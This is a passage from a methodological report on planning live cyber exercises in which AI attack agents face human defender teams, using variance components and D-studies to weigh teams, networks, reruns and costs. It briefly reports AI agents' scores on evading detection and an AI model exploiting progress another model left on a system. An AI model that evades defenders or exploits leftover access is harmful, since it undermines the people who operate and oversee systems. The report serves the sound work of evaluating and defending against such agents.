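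Those benchmarks already had between 33 and 307 tasks each, so there was little task error left to remove. Cyber trials start from one or two networks, so the benchmark results don't show that a cyber exercise can do without more networks. Under the invented components, with four teams and two reruns per cell, the generalizability coefficient would be .53 with two networks, .90 with 100 and .91 with an unlimited number.

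The form of the argument does carry over. If the organisers of a cyber trial keep the same four defender teams, the agent-by-team variance limits the precision of the results, however many networks or reruns they add. Whether this limit matters depends on the size of that variance, which can't be inferred from scaffold results because a scaffold is part of the attacking system and a defender team works against that system.

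Hardy and colleagues also measured how similarly the same models would rank under two different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Values for individual benchmarks ranged from 0.151 to 0.852. On some benchmarks, the choice of scaffold affected the ranking more than lasting differences between the models did. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves.

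An agent in a cyber trial is a complete system in this sense, so the higher range applies. Organisers shouldn't expect to match it, because the large number of tasks and the variety of systems raise the coefficient. A trial that compares three leading agents on two networks has fewer tasks and less varied systems.

Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. If the variance between models stays the same, the error variance falls by almost three-quarters. Tasks in one benchmark resemble each other because the same people built them for the same purpose, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest.

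The same probably holds for hand-built networks, so twelve networks built by one group of engineers may provide less evidence than twelve built by six groups, two from each. But the projection, as Hardy and colleagues state, assumes that a new benchmark is as informative as the old ones and costs nothing to set up. The second assumption is false for cyber ranges, which can take months to build.

The study provides almost no information about rerun noise because its data rarely include repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task. Without those repeats, the analysis can't separate chance from the interaction between model, scaffold and task. The main statistical model also uses log-odds, which fix the size of the residual in advance. On AISI's ranges, by contrast, ten or twelve attempts in one cell isolate rerun noise for that cell, but one or two networks are too few to show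 how much that noise differs elsewhere or how agents interact with networks.

A better study would run several agents on several networks and repeat every combination, or cell. The results could then be summarised with an intraclass correlation, which is the share of single-run variance that comes from lasting differences between cells, and also the correlation between two reruns from the same cell. A value of 1 means that a rerun always repeats the first result, and 0 means that a rerun is as informative as a run in a new cell. The correlation is undefined for an agent that always succeeds on every network, because its results don't vary.

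### How defenders could change rerun noise

In a defended network, a small early difference between two agent reruns can decide the outcome. If an agent tries ten wrong passwords, the failures may set off an alert, and a defender who sees it may disconnect the machine. On an undefended range, the agent can wait and try an eleventh.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an agent always completes a 32-step attack when nobody resists, so its rerun noise is zero. If defenders then have a 2% chance at each step of noticing the agent and shutting it out for good, and luck alone decides whether they do, the agent would complete about 52% of its attacks. Rerun noise would rise from zero to .25 for success or failure, and from zero to .12 for the share of steps completed, which is more than three times the value in the invented components. With a 10% chance at each step,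 the agent would complete only 3% of its attacks, and the noise in success or failure would fall back to .03.

Defenders could also make reruns more alike. If every route to the objective passes through one server, and the team always isolates that server as soon as it raises an alert, every attack would stop at the same step. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time without resistance would then fail every time, and its rerun noise would drop from .21 to zero. Automated protection seems more likely than human defenders to have this effect, because it responds to the same action in the same way. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection and gave uniform results for each agent, but this could equally be because two agents were far too strong for the network and one was too weak.

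Rerun noise measured without defenders may therefore be higher or lower than in a live match, and there is no general correction. Undefended results are more useful for finding an agent's usual speed and the steps where it tends to get stuck. Organisers who have only undefended figures should calculate the precision of their planned exercise for several values of rerun noise, including values well above the undefended one.

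The gap between agents may also change. In a test by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Yet GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If a defended match depends mostly on staying unnoticed, two agents that look far apart on an undefended range could be close together. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The evasion scores don't predict the result of a live match, because a defender team may miss an obvious alert or find a quiet intruder by accident.

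Reruns can influence one another even when no person is there to learn from them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made earlier on the same system. In a trial, an account or software left behind by the first agent would make the second match easier, and the second agent would wrongly get credit for a better attack. Restoring the snapshot prevents this if the snapshot covers every machine in the network, including shared servers, and the agent keeps no notes from the previous match. Organisers can check by searching for traces of the last attack before each new match.

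## How much results change between defender teams

Organisers would measure how much an AI agent's results depend on the defending team by having the agent attack several human teams, each at least twice. The Standoff exercise, where human teams faced AI attackers, came close to this design, but its published results include no repeated matches. Other evidence comes from five people who defended a network against an automated tool, from student competitions with human attackers, and from military studies outside cyber security.

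### Five people against an automated attacker

In the experiment by Nyberg and colleagues, five people each defended the network once, alone, against Lore, the automated attack tool. Three faced a "guided" version of Lore, which ignored machines off the fastest route to the payroll server. The other two faced an "exploratory" version, which picked its targets more randomly and had more kinds of attack available. Penalty points depend on how important each affected machine is and how long it stays compromised or cut off, so lower totals are better.

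| Person | Version of Lore | Damage from the attack | Disruption from the defence | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Guided | 1,568 | 804 | 2,372 |
| B | Guided | 2,462 | 1,035 | 3,497 |
| C | Guided | 2,393 | 606 | 2,999 |
| D | Exploratory | 2,058 | 1,075 | 3,133 |
| E | Exploratory | 1,554 | 1,063 | 2,617 |

B's total was almost 50% higher than A's against the same version of Lore. Across both versions, the standard deviation between people was about 510 points, but this estimate has only three degrees of freedom. Even if each score measured a person's skill exactly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about 290 to 1,890 points.

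The scores also depend partly on chance, and nobody defended twice. The automated defenders in the same experiment suggest how large the effect of chance could be. They followed fixed rules, so their results varied between sessions only because the attack, the simulated employees or the network behaved differently. Against guided Lore, with simulated employees at work, the standard deviation between sessions was 117 points when nobody responded to the attack and 694 points for the most successful automated defender that did respond. The three people who faced this version had a standard deviation of 564 points. If chance affected their scores as little as it did in the sessions without a response, about 96% of the variance between them came from skill. If it affected them as much as it did the automated defender's, the estimated variance from skill would be negative. Five people are too few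 to show whether skill or chance mattered more.

The guided attack also gave good defenders little chance to show their skill. A defender that did nothing lost 2,883 points on average, slightly less than the human average of 2,956, and only A did better than doing nothing. Against exploratory Lore, a defender that did nothing lost 10,875 points, while the two people lost 2,875 on average. Losses to the two versions of the attacker therefore differed by almost 8,000 points without a defence, but by less than 100 with a human defender. Different people faced each version, but the gap in skill would have to be enormous to explain this. Human defenders can evidently reduce the differences between attackers as well as add variation of their own.

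Real teams would have more ways to differ than these five people did. They got all their information from one dashboard and could only switch off machines or block their traffic. A team in a live exercise can also change passwords, fix the weakness that let the attacker in, and divide the work well or badly.

A technical fault can also look like a difference in skill. In some early rounds, Lore malfunctioned and attacked poorly, and Nyberg and colleagues at first credited the defending programs. They found the mistake by comparing those rounds with undefended sessions, and from then on they began each day with one.

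### Rankings from student competitions

In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend networks against human attackers. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes two rounds of the western regional contest in which the company's AI model, Claude, also defended a network. Claude finished tenth of 28 teams in the eight-hour qualifier and sixth of nine in the final, which lasted 16 hours over two days.

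Anthropic gives the rankings but no point totals, so nobody can calculate a variance from them. The nine finalists could have finished a few points apart or hundreds. The competition's organisers could learn more by comparing the points of teams that played in both rounds. If the teams that did well in the qualifier also led the final, lasting differences between teams probably mattered more than luck or the particular network.

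That comparison would still understate how much student teams differ in general, because weak teams don't reach the final. If team strength were normally distributed and exactly the strongest third went through, the variance among finalists would be only about 28% of the variance among all entrants. Exercises that invite only experienced teams have the same problem, so an organiser who wants results for ordinary company security departments would need to assume a larger team component than such exercises suggest.

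Claude also faced easier conditions than the human teams. The attackers targeted it less aggressively in the qualifier, and in the final it did not have to protect physical devices such as security cameras. In a variance analysis, both advantages would look like skill. Organisers can make unequal attacker effort less likely by giving an AI attacker the same instructions and budget against every team, but they would still have to give every team the same equipment to protect.

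### Tank crews

Shavelson reports a variance analysis of many human teams that each performed twice, which the cyber studies lack. At an army training centre in Germany in 1971, 45 tank crews carried out a live-fire attack mission, once by day and once at night. The crews were the attackers and had no human opponent. A single observer scored each run, and the scores ranged from 210 to 1,150. The crews came from three companies, each with three platoons of five crews.

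| Source | Variance component | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | 15,968 | 38% |
| Platoon | 1,607 | 4% |
| Company | 0 (the estimate was negative) | 0% |
| Occasion | 3,573 | 9% |
| Company by occasion | 3,539 | 9% |
| Platoon by occasion | 3,436 | 8% |
| Crew by occasion, including chance | 13,448 | 32% |

Lasting differences between crews were the largest source of variance. The crew-by-occasion component was almost as large, but it may reflect a crew doing better by day than at night, having a strict observer, or being lucky. The two runs differed in all these respects, so an analyst can't separate these causes. Shavelson gives a generalizability coefficient of .48 for a crew's score on one occasion and .65 for the average of two.

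Crews from the same platoon differed almost as much in general strength as crews from different platoons. The company averages of 693, 763 and 771 were closer together than the variation at lower levels would predict, so the estimated company variance component was negative. Shared leadership and training seem to have had little effect on a crew's overall strength. They may have had more effect on how a crew coped with particular conditions, because the company-by-occasion and platoon-by-occasion components together are more than four times the platoon component. These estimates are rough because they come from only three companies and two occasions.

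If cyber defence works the same way, five teams from one large organisation could vary almost as much in general skill as five teams from different organisations, and they would be much easier to recruit. But they might share a weakness on certain networks, and the organisers would miss it if they recruited only from that organisation.

### People who are good at some tasks and poor at others

Studies of individual military work found that a person's results depended heavily on the task. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes a test of 26 machinist's mates, who run the machinery in a ship's engine room. Each did 11 tasks, including reading gauges, operating equipment and dealing with emergencies. Two examiners scored every task by the share of steps the sailor got right, much as organisers can score a cyberattack by the share of steps the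 agent completes.

The two examiners' total scores correlated at .97 or higher, but sailors' scores on one task had an average correlation of only .19 with their scores on another. Leaving aside differences in difficulty between the tasks, general ability therefore accounted for roughly 19% of the variance in a single task score. The remaining 81% came from chance and the person-by-task interaction. Averaging all 11 tasks raised the reliability to .72, which the National Research Council calls relatively modest.

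Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, compared these sailors with 150 Marines and with schoolchildren doing practical science and mathematics. They concluded that in all these settings the choice of tasks was the main source of error and trained raters added very little. They recommend using more tasks and advise against making the tasks more alike. A cyber exercise organiser could make teams' results look more consistent by building near-identical networks, but the results would then apply to fewer kinds of network.

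The finding on raters applies less readily to cyber exercises. The Navy's examiners were retired machinist's mates with extensive training who checked off steps that a sailor either did or didn't do. Raters have more room to disagree when they judge the quality of an incident report.

### A range for the team component

The correlation between teams' scores in two situations is one way to compare these studies with a cyber exercise. With the invented one-agent components, teams' scores from single matches on two networks would correlate at .016/(.016 + .010 + .036) = .26, where .016 is the team component.

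| Who performs | What differs between the two scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tank crews | The same mission by day and at night | .48 |
| Machinist's mates | Two different engine-room tasks | .19 |
| Defender teams (invented components) | Two different networks, with one match on each | .26 |

The gap between .48 and .19 is probably due in large part to the tank crews repeating one mission while the sailors switched between quite different jobs. Two office networks with the same software are more like the tank crews' repeated mission, whereas an office network and an industrial control system are more like two of the sailors' engine-room tasks.

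If the interaction and rerun noise keep their invented values, a correlation of .19 implies a team component of about .011, and .48 implies about .042. Organisers without a pilot could plan with both values as well as the .016. In the invented exercise with four teams, two networks and two matches per cell, the standard error would be .14 with the low value and .17 with the high one. The difference is small because much of the error comes from having so few networks. The team component would matter more if the organisers treated the two networks as fixed, since the standard error would then range from .08 to .12.

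### Why cyber defence teams may differ more or less

The true value could also lie outside this range, partly because team results depend on how members' skills combine. Suppose teams of five form at random from people whose skill follows a normal distribution. If a team is as strong as the average of its members, the variance between teams will be a fifth of the variance between individuals. If the best member decides the outcome, because that person spots every intrusion, the proportion will be about 45%. Real teams differ more than randomly formed ones, because a company with a good reputation can hire several strong people. The scores of Lore's five opponents therefore can't be treated as the scores of five teams, even apart from the small sample.

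Familiarity with the tools could widen the gaps between teams, because a team that uses the exercise's monitoring software every day has an advantage over one that normally uses a competing product. Whether this advantage should count as a real difference between teams depends on the universe of generalization. If the organisers want to know how an agent would do against teams using their usual tools, the advantage is a side effect of the exercise, and they should let teams bring their own tools or practise with the new ones first.

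An agent's results would vary less between defender teams if the teams shared playbooks, which are written procedures for responding to certain kinds of incident. Teams that follow the same playbook will tend to isolate the same machine after the same alert. They will also tend to overlook the same kinds of attack, so some scenarios would be hard for every team and others easy for every team, which would increase the scenario component.

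In a long attack, a small difference in defender skill can greatly change how often the agent succeeds. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, the agent would complete 72% of its attempts against a team with a 1% chance of shutting it out at each step, and 38% against a team with a 3% chance. Against teams with chances of 10% and 12%, also two percentage points apart, it would complete about 3% and 2%, and an analyst would find hardly any difference between the teams. The team component depends on how evenly matched the agent and the teams are, so organisers can't safely use an estimate from human attackers for a much stronger AI agent.

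### Why AI defenders can't replace human teams in the estimate

AI defenders are cheaper than people and available at any hour, so organisers may want to use them to estimate the team component. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders reduced an AI attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setting. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker compromised all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when an AI agent defended them. On a company network, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 cut the number of compromised machines from 11 of 13 to about six and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace.

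The results also varied with the defending model. A smaller model, alias2-mini, matched Opus 4.6 on the military scenario, but on the company network it lost 11 machines, as many as with no defence. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it failed to replace passwords and locked itself out. Ranking the two defenders by time to detection would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by machines lost.

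An analyst could treat these two models as two teams and calculate a variance component, but it would describe differences among AI models, which in generalizability theory are a different universe of defenders from human teams. Human teams differ in experience, staffing and how well their members work together, and the choice of model need not affect results by the same amount as those differences do.

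Running many copies of one model doesn't help either. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, held 23 fifteen-minute matches between two sides that each attacked and defended. Both sides used Claude Sonnet 4 and guarded identical machines. Twelve matches were draws and 11 had a winner, one by 350 to 100. That gap can only reflect chance or small differences in the set-up, though between human teams it would suggest a large difference in skill. Three of the 11 wins came from breaking into the opponent's machine and capturing a flag, and the other eight came from keeping one's own services running better than the opponent did.

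Copies of a model are also likely to share its weaknesses. During the student competition, Claude could never log on to one server because every login played an aquarium animation, drawn in text characters, that filled the model's working memory. The software then summarised the session for a fresh copy of Claude, and the task of logging on was lost. Ten copies of Claude entered as ten teams would probably all have failed there. An analyst would have concluded that teams hardly differ and that the server is nearly impossible to defend, even though most people would have ignored the animation.

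AI defenders are still useful before the human teams arrive. They can start each match with no memory of the last, so organisers can use them to measure the rerun noise of a defended network without the learning that occurs in human teams. Organisers can also use them to check whether defending the network affects the score. The guided version of Lore would have failed this check, because none of the automated defenders did better against it than a defender that did nothing.

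## Comparing designs with the same number of matches

Once organisers have estimates of the variance components, they can use a D-study to compare possible exercises. The example here has one agent and 24 matches, and uses the invented one-agent components: .016 for teams, .028 for scenarios, .010 for team by scenario and .036 for reruns. For now, it treats these values as exactly known and assumes that every match costs the same, regardless of team or network.

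### Four ways to use 24 matches

The label 4×3×2 stands for four teams, three scenarios and two matches in each cell. The projected absolute error variance for that design is

.016/4 + .028/3 + .010/12 + .036/24 = .0040 + .0093 + .0008 + .0015 = .0157

The standard error is .125. The table below repeats the calculation for three other designs. The terms don't always add up to the total because of rounding.

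| Design (invented components) | Team | Scenario | Team by scenario | Rerun | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×3×4 | .0080 | .0093 | .0017 | .0015 | .0205 | .143 |
| 4×3×2 | .0040 | .0093 | .0008 | .0015 | .0157 | .125 |
| 8×3×1 | .0020 | .0093 | .0004 | .0015 | .0133 | .115 |
| 4×6×1 | .0040 | .0047 | .0004 | .0015 | .0106 | .103 |

All four designs have 24 matches, so they average out rerun noise equally well. They differ only in how many teams and networks those matches cover. Starting from 4×3×2, doubling the teams removes .0024 of error variance, and doubling the networks removes .0051, about twice as much.

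Even the best of the four designs is not very precise. If the agent averaged .40, a conventional 95% interval would be about .20 to .60 under 4×6×1 and about .12 to .68 under 2×3×4.

Each team also plays fewer matches under 8×3×1 (three) than under 2×3×4 (12), which gives it less chance to learn the agent's habits. The projection does not account for this advantage of 8×3×1.

### Why new teams or networks are never worse than reruns

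The pattern in the table holds for any values of the components. Suppose a design has n_d teams, n_s scenarios and n_r matches per cell, and the organisers replace every rerun with a match by a new team on the same network. The number of teams rises to n_d × n_r, each cell now has one match, and the total number of matches stays the same. The rerun and scenario terms therefore don't change, while the other two terms shrink. The error variance falls by

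(1 − 1/n_r) × [team variance/n_d + team-by-scenario variance/(n_d n_s)]

No part of this expression can be negative, so the change can't raise the projected error. Going from 4×3×2 to 8×3×1, for example, lowers it by half of .0040 + .0008, which is the .0024 found above. The same argument works for new networks, with scenario variance/n_s in place of the team term. If teams don't differ and don't interact with networks, adding teams in place of reruns leaves the projected error unchanged. Hardy and colleagues prove the equivalent result for spreading a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks.

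A more general version of the proof covers uneven schedules. The variance of an average depends on the effects that each pair of matches shares. Two matches with the same team share that team's effect, two on the same network share the network's effect, and two in the same cell share both effects and the interaction. Giving one of the matches to a new team can reduce what that match shares with the others but cannot add to it, so the variance of the average cannot increase.

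For 24 matches, the error variance is smallest when 24 teams play one match each, all on different networks. The error variance would then be .090/24 = .0038 and the standard error .061. Few organisers could afford this design, but it shows how much precision they lose by reusing teams and networks.

The proof still allows some designs with fewer reruns to be worse. A 12×2×1 exercise has no reruns and three times as many teams as a 4×3×2 exercise, but its error variance is higher, at .0173, because it has one fewer network. Teams and networks added in place of reruns must also belong to the universe of generalization. A pilot still needs some reruns to separate rerun noise from the team-by-scenario interaction.

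### The best ratio of teams to networks

With one match per cell and 24 matches, the number of teams times the number of networks must be 24. The interaction and rerun terms are then the same for every choice, so only the team and scenario terms matter:

.016/n_d + .028/n_s

Multiplying these two terms together gives .016 × .028/24, whichever numbers the organisers choose. When two positive numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best design therefore makes the team and scenario terms equal, which requires

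n_d/n_s = team variance/scenario variance = .016/.028 = .57

The exact solution is 3.7 teams and 6.5 networks, so 4×6×1 is the best design in whole numbers.

| Teams × networks, one match per cell | 2×12 | 3×8 | 4×6 | 6×4 | 8×3 | 12×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance (invented components) | .0123 | .0108 | .0106 | .0116 | .0133 | .0173 |

The error changes little near the best ratio. Suppose the organisers had swapped the two variances, and the true values were .028 for teams and .016 for networks. The best design would then be 6×4×1, but the error variance of their chosen 4×6×1 design would be only 9% higher. They therefore need only a rough idea of the ratio, and a small pilot won't give them more than that.

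If the organisers face a limit on teams plus networks instead of on matches, the best ratio of teams to networks, ignoring the smaller terms, is the square root of the variance ratio, or .76 here. With a total of ten teams and networks, that gives 4.3 teams and 5.7 networks, which again rounds to four and six. The two rules differ more when one variance is much larger than the other. If the scenario variance were nine times the team variance, the organisers should have nine networks per team under a limit on matches, but only three under a limit on teams plus networks.

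### The limit on each purchase

Adding more teams, scenarios or reruns alone leaves the error from other sources in place. The next table shows the effect of making each of these unlimited, one at a time, starting from the 4×3×2 design.

| Unlimited supply of | Error variance that remains (invented components) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | .0142 | .119 |
| Teams | .0093 | .097 |
| Networks | .0040 | .063 |

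Unlimited reruns would only reduce the standard error from .125 to .119. The 8×3×1 design does better with 24 matches.

Such limits mean that some targets require a very large number of matches. Suppose a sponsor wants a standard error of .10 with one match per cell. With three networks, the organisers would need 47 teams and 141 matches, because even an unlimited number of teams would only reduce the standard error to .097. With six networks, they would need five teams and 30 matches.

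*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured a limit of this kind in benchmarks where a language model judges other models' answers. The main study covered 350,000 judgments by nine judge models, most of them on 42 AI systems, with every answer graded three times. Some judges favour particular systems, and adding questions can't reduce the error from this interaction between judge and system, just as adding tasks can't reduce the error from having few scaffolds.

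On a set of questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, the generalizability coefficient with one judge could not exceed .60, however many questions Anand added. The limit rose to about .80 when Anand excluded three judges (one chosen for its weakness, one older model and one duplicate) and kept only the six current-generation ones. The limit therefore depends on the universe of judges as well as on the benchmark.

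Anand also calculated how many more questions are needed with one judge than with two. Under MT-Bench's own grading instructions, two judges with 30 questions reached a coefficient of .75, the same as one judge with 77 questions. With one judge, no number of questions was enough to reach .80, because the limit was .798. An earlier fit of the same protocol, on slightly different data, put the limit at .804 and the requirement at 860 questions. When the target is this close to the limit, the projected number of questions is almost meaningless, because a tiny change in the estimates can put the target out of reach.

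Similarly, with the full set of invented components, the coefficient for a trial with a single defender team can't exceed .010/(.010 + .004) = .71, however many networks the organisers build.

A limit can also be too high to matter. When Anand asked the judges to pick the better of two answers instead of grading them, they agreed far more about the systems, and the limit for one judge rose to .986. The interval was wide, from .934 to 1.000, because the analysis included only 11 systems. But the answer shown first had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points, so evaluators have to show each pair in both orders to balance this bias. Cyber organisers could likewise find that a different scoring rule reduces the agent-by-team interaction less expensively than extra teams would.

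### More data and worse intervals

If analysts count only rerun noise, collecting more data can make their conclusions less trustworthy. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Messing had three AI judges score the comparisons with five versions of the instructions, and treated the average across all judges and versions as the true value. A conventional 95% interval based on one judge and one version was reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, it contained the true value only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around one judge's scores.

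The invented cyber exercise behaves in the same way. Under 4×3×2, an interval that allows only for rerun noise would extend .076 either side of the agent's average. If errors follow a normal distribution, it would contain the universe score about 46% of the time instead of 95%. Doubling the reruns would add 24 matches and narrow the interval, which would then contain the universe score only about 34% of the time.

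Published agent results have the same problem. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard account only for variation between reruns of those tasks. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none remained separate after Messing allowed for variation between tasks and between scaffolds. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as "lower bounds on the uncertainty".

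### How the claim changes the best design

The calculations so far treat both teams and networks as random. Fixing either facet may change the best purchase.

| Claim (invented components) | 2×3×4 | 4×3×2 | 8×3×1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any team, any network | .0205 | .0157 | .0133 |
| Any team, these three networks | .0112 | .0063 | .0039 |
| These teams, these three networks | .0015 | .0015 | .0015 |

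For a company interested only in its own three networks, the standard error is .080 for 4×3×2 and .063 for 8×3×1. Doubling the teams reduces it by 21%, compared with 8% when the claim covers networks in general. The 4×6×1 design no longer makes sense, because half its matches would be on networks the company doesn't own.

A company that cares only about its own security team on one particular network should run only repeat matches of that pairing. Using all 24 matches this way would give an error variance of .0015 and a standard error of .039. A 4×3×2 exercise would include only two matches of that pairing, and their average would have a standard error of .134. However, the team would learn the attack as matches were repeated, so the company may have to settle for two or three matches and a less precise answer.

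If the company instead wants to know how its own team would do on networks in general, it should use its matches to cover more networks. Testing one team on 24 networks would give a standard error of .056.

Researchers in other fields face the same choice when they report reliability. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), a study of 889 datasets, notes that a coefficient for random test items cannot exceed the one for fixed items. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) calculates both versions for human and AI essay markers, and shows that the usual agreement coefficient between two markers corresponds to one random marker and one fixed essay prompt. It describes the version with random prompts as more desirable because most investigators want their results to apply to other prompts. A cyber organiser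 who reports how consistently an agent performs on one network is treating the network as fixed, like the essay prompt.

### Ranking several agents

When the purpose is to rank agents that all face the same teams and networks, the relative error is what matters. Using the full set of invented components, the relative error variance for 4×3×2 is

.004/4 + .010/3 + .004/12 + .036/24 = .0062

The generalizability coefficient is .010/.0162 = .62. The dependability index, which uses the absolute error variance of .0157, is .39. The exercise would therefore be considerably better at ranking agents than at measuring their levels of performance.

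These figures require 24 matches per agent. Three agents would need 72 matches, and each of the four teams would play 18. If the organisers had only 24 matches to divide among three agents, each agent would play eight. With two teams and four networks, the generalizability coefficient would then be .51.

The best ratio of teams to networks also changes, because the effects that all agents share cancel out. It now depends on the agent-by-team variance divided by the agent-by-scenario variance, .004/.010 = .40, so the best design has slightly more networks per team than before. For 24 matches per agent, 4×6×1 and 3×8×1 both give a coefficient of .70.

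Anand prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that an evaluation can reliably detect, which is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference and doesn't depend on the variance between systems. Even with 42 systems, the interval for that variance was more than 100% of the estimate, whereas the smallest detectable difference was accurate to about 7%. An exercise with three agents would provide far less information about how much agents differ, so the case for reporting the detectable difference is even stronger there. In the invented example, the smallest detectable difference is .22 under 4×3×2 and .18 under 4×6×1.

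An organiser can compare such a figure with the differences people expect to find. Anand did this for 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, and all were smaller than the smallest difference the benchmark could detect under Anand's grading scale. The improvements may have been real, but one judge scoring the benchmark's usual number of questions could not have shown this reliably.

### Tests of whether projections hold

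The available tests of D-study projections come from benchmarks, search engines and essay marking, where data are much cheaper than in live cyber exercises.

Messing tested whether a D-study improves the use of a fixed budget. The test used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, so Messing could compare each estimate of a model's accuracy with a known value. One strategy was to ask every question three times, and another was to ask as many different questions as possible, once each. The strategy based on the D-study began with a pilot of 30 questions, in which questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3%. The strategy was therefore to add new questions until the pool of 200 ran out, and then new wordings.

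Asking every question three times produced between 1.6 and 2.4 times as much error as following the D-study. Asking each question once stopped reducing error when the questions ran out, and at large budgets it produced about twice as much error as following the D-study. This is good evidence for the advice to add new conditions before reruns. But the simulations seem to have used the same 200 questions throughout, so the test doesn't show that the projection would hold on a new set.

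Messing's test on Chatbot Arena is much weaker. Messing used the D-study to project how much averaging over judges and prompts would reduce the error in each of four categories, and compared these projections with the observed improvement in agreement with human voters. The rank correlation was .80, but with only four categories, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in six.

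Urbano (2016) used simulation in *Test Collection Reliability* to study the bias of such projections for search-engine evaluations. Because the simulation fixed each system's true score in advance, Urbano could compare the projected accuracy with the real accuracy. The usual estimates, including the generalizability coefficient, tended to underestimate accuracy. Non-normal scores made little difference. These results are reassuring, but they don't show what happens when the real universe differs from the simulated one.

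Essay marking is an example of that problem. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, had 24 automated scoring systems mark two essays by each of 300 candidates, then repeated the analysis with 78 candidates from the following year's examination. Because the design was the same, this tests whether the variance components carry over, not whether a projection to a different design is accurate. The generalizability coefficient hardly changed, from .773 to .769, but the dependability index fell from .763 to .533.

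These coefficients imply that the absolute error variance rose from about 31% of the variance between candidates to about 88%, while the relative error stayed near 30%. Something had shifted everybody's scores up or down, possibly the difficulty of the essay tasks. With only two tasks per candidate, the original analysis had a single degree of freedom for estimating how much tasks differ, and its estimate was less than 1% of the variance. A cyber pilot with two networks could underestimate the scenario component in the same way. Its projections might then be accurate for ranking agents but wrong for their absolute scores.

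The number of conditions needed can also depend on who takes the test. Gui cites a study by Wilson and colleagues in which two essay prompts per genre were enough for a reliability of .90 among most school writers, but struggling writers needed four or five. This is another reason to run the pilot with an agent of similar strength.

Faulty data can mislead a D-study more than any of this. One of Messing's MMLU prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off before the model reached a choice. Messing excluded that prompt, because marking the incomplete answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from less than 3% to 70%. A planner would then have spent the budget on new prompt wordings. A defender team whose monitoring software failed could inflate the team component just as badly.

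Anand's study had the opposite fault, with rerun noise estimated at zero. The service that passed requests to the judge models at first returned stored copies of their earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeats. Anand discovered this because the log recorded an identifier for every response. Cyber organisers should keep similar records and check that each rerun in a pilot is a fresh attempt by the agent.

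## Adding costs and allowing for uncertain variance estimates

The comparisons so far assumed that every match costs the same. In practice, organisers pay more for a match against a newly recruited team than for one against a team already taking part, and engineers must build each new network. Replacing reruns with new teams never raises the projected error when the number of matches is fixed, but it can when the budget is fixed, because the same money covers fewer matches.

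### What organisers pay for

Organisers pay for a scenario once, when engineers design, build and test it. They also pay once for each team, to recruit its members, bring them to the exercise and train them on its tools. Every match then takes hours of the team's time, staff to run the network and check the score, and a fee for running the AI model. If every team plays every scenario, the total is

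Cost = (scenario price × n_s) + (team price × n_d) + (match price × n_d n_s n_r)

The match price includes the model's fee. Costs that don't depend on the design, such as the final report, should come off the budget first.

The model's fee is usually the smallest cost. AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices, a range run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168.

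People cost much more. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received a flat $2,000 and agreed to work at least ten hours, so the pay was at most $200 an hour. The average US salary quoted in the study is equivalent to about $60 an hour. These people were attackers, but defenders with similar experience probably earn similar amounts. A team of five would cost $8,000 for an eight-hour match at the higher rate and $2,400 at the lower. Volunteer teams may charge nothing, although their employers still lose the working time.

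Supervision can also cost more than the model. Two versions of the agent that Lin and colleagues built cost $291 and $944 for 16 hours, or about $18 and $59 an hour. A member of the research team watched the agents throughout, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Two people's wages would probably exceed the hourly cost of the cheaper version. An isolated range should need less supervision than a network in daily use, but organisers should still include the cost of supervision in the match price.

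The published figures for networks are mostly build times and sizes. The Straits Times reports that Zero Energy took five months to build. If two engineers had worked on it full time at the salary that Lin and colleagues quote, their pay alone would have been about $104,000. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes a larger project, a working power-generation system for the 16 defender teams in NATO's Locked Shields exercise. It combined about 70 physical control devices with 100 virtual machines. Engineers can copy virtual machines cheaply for each team, but teams must take turns on physical equipment unless the organisers buy more.

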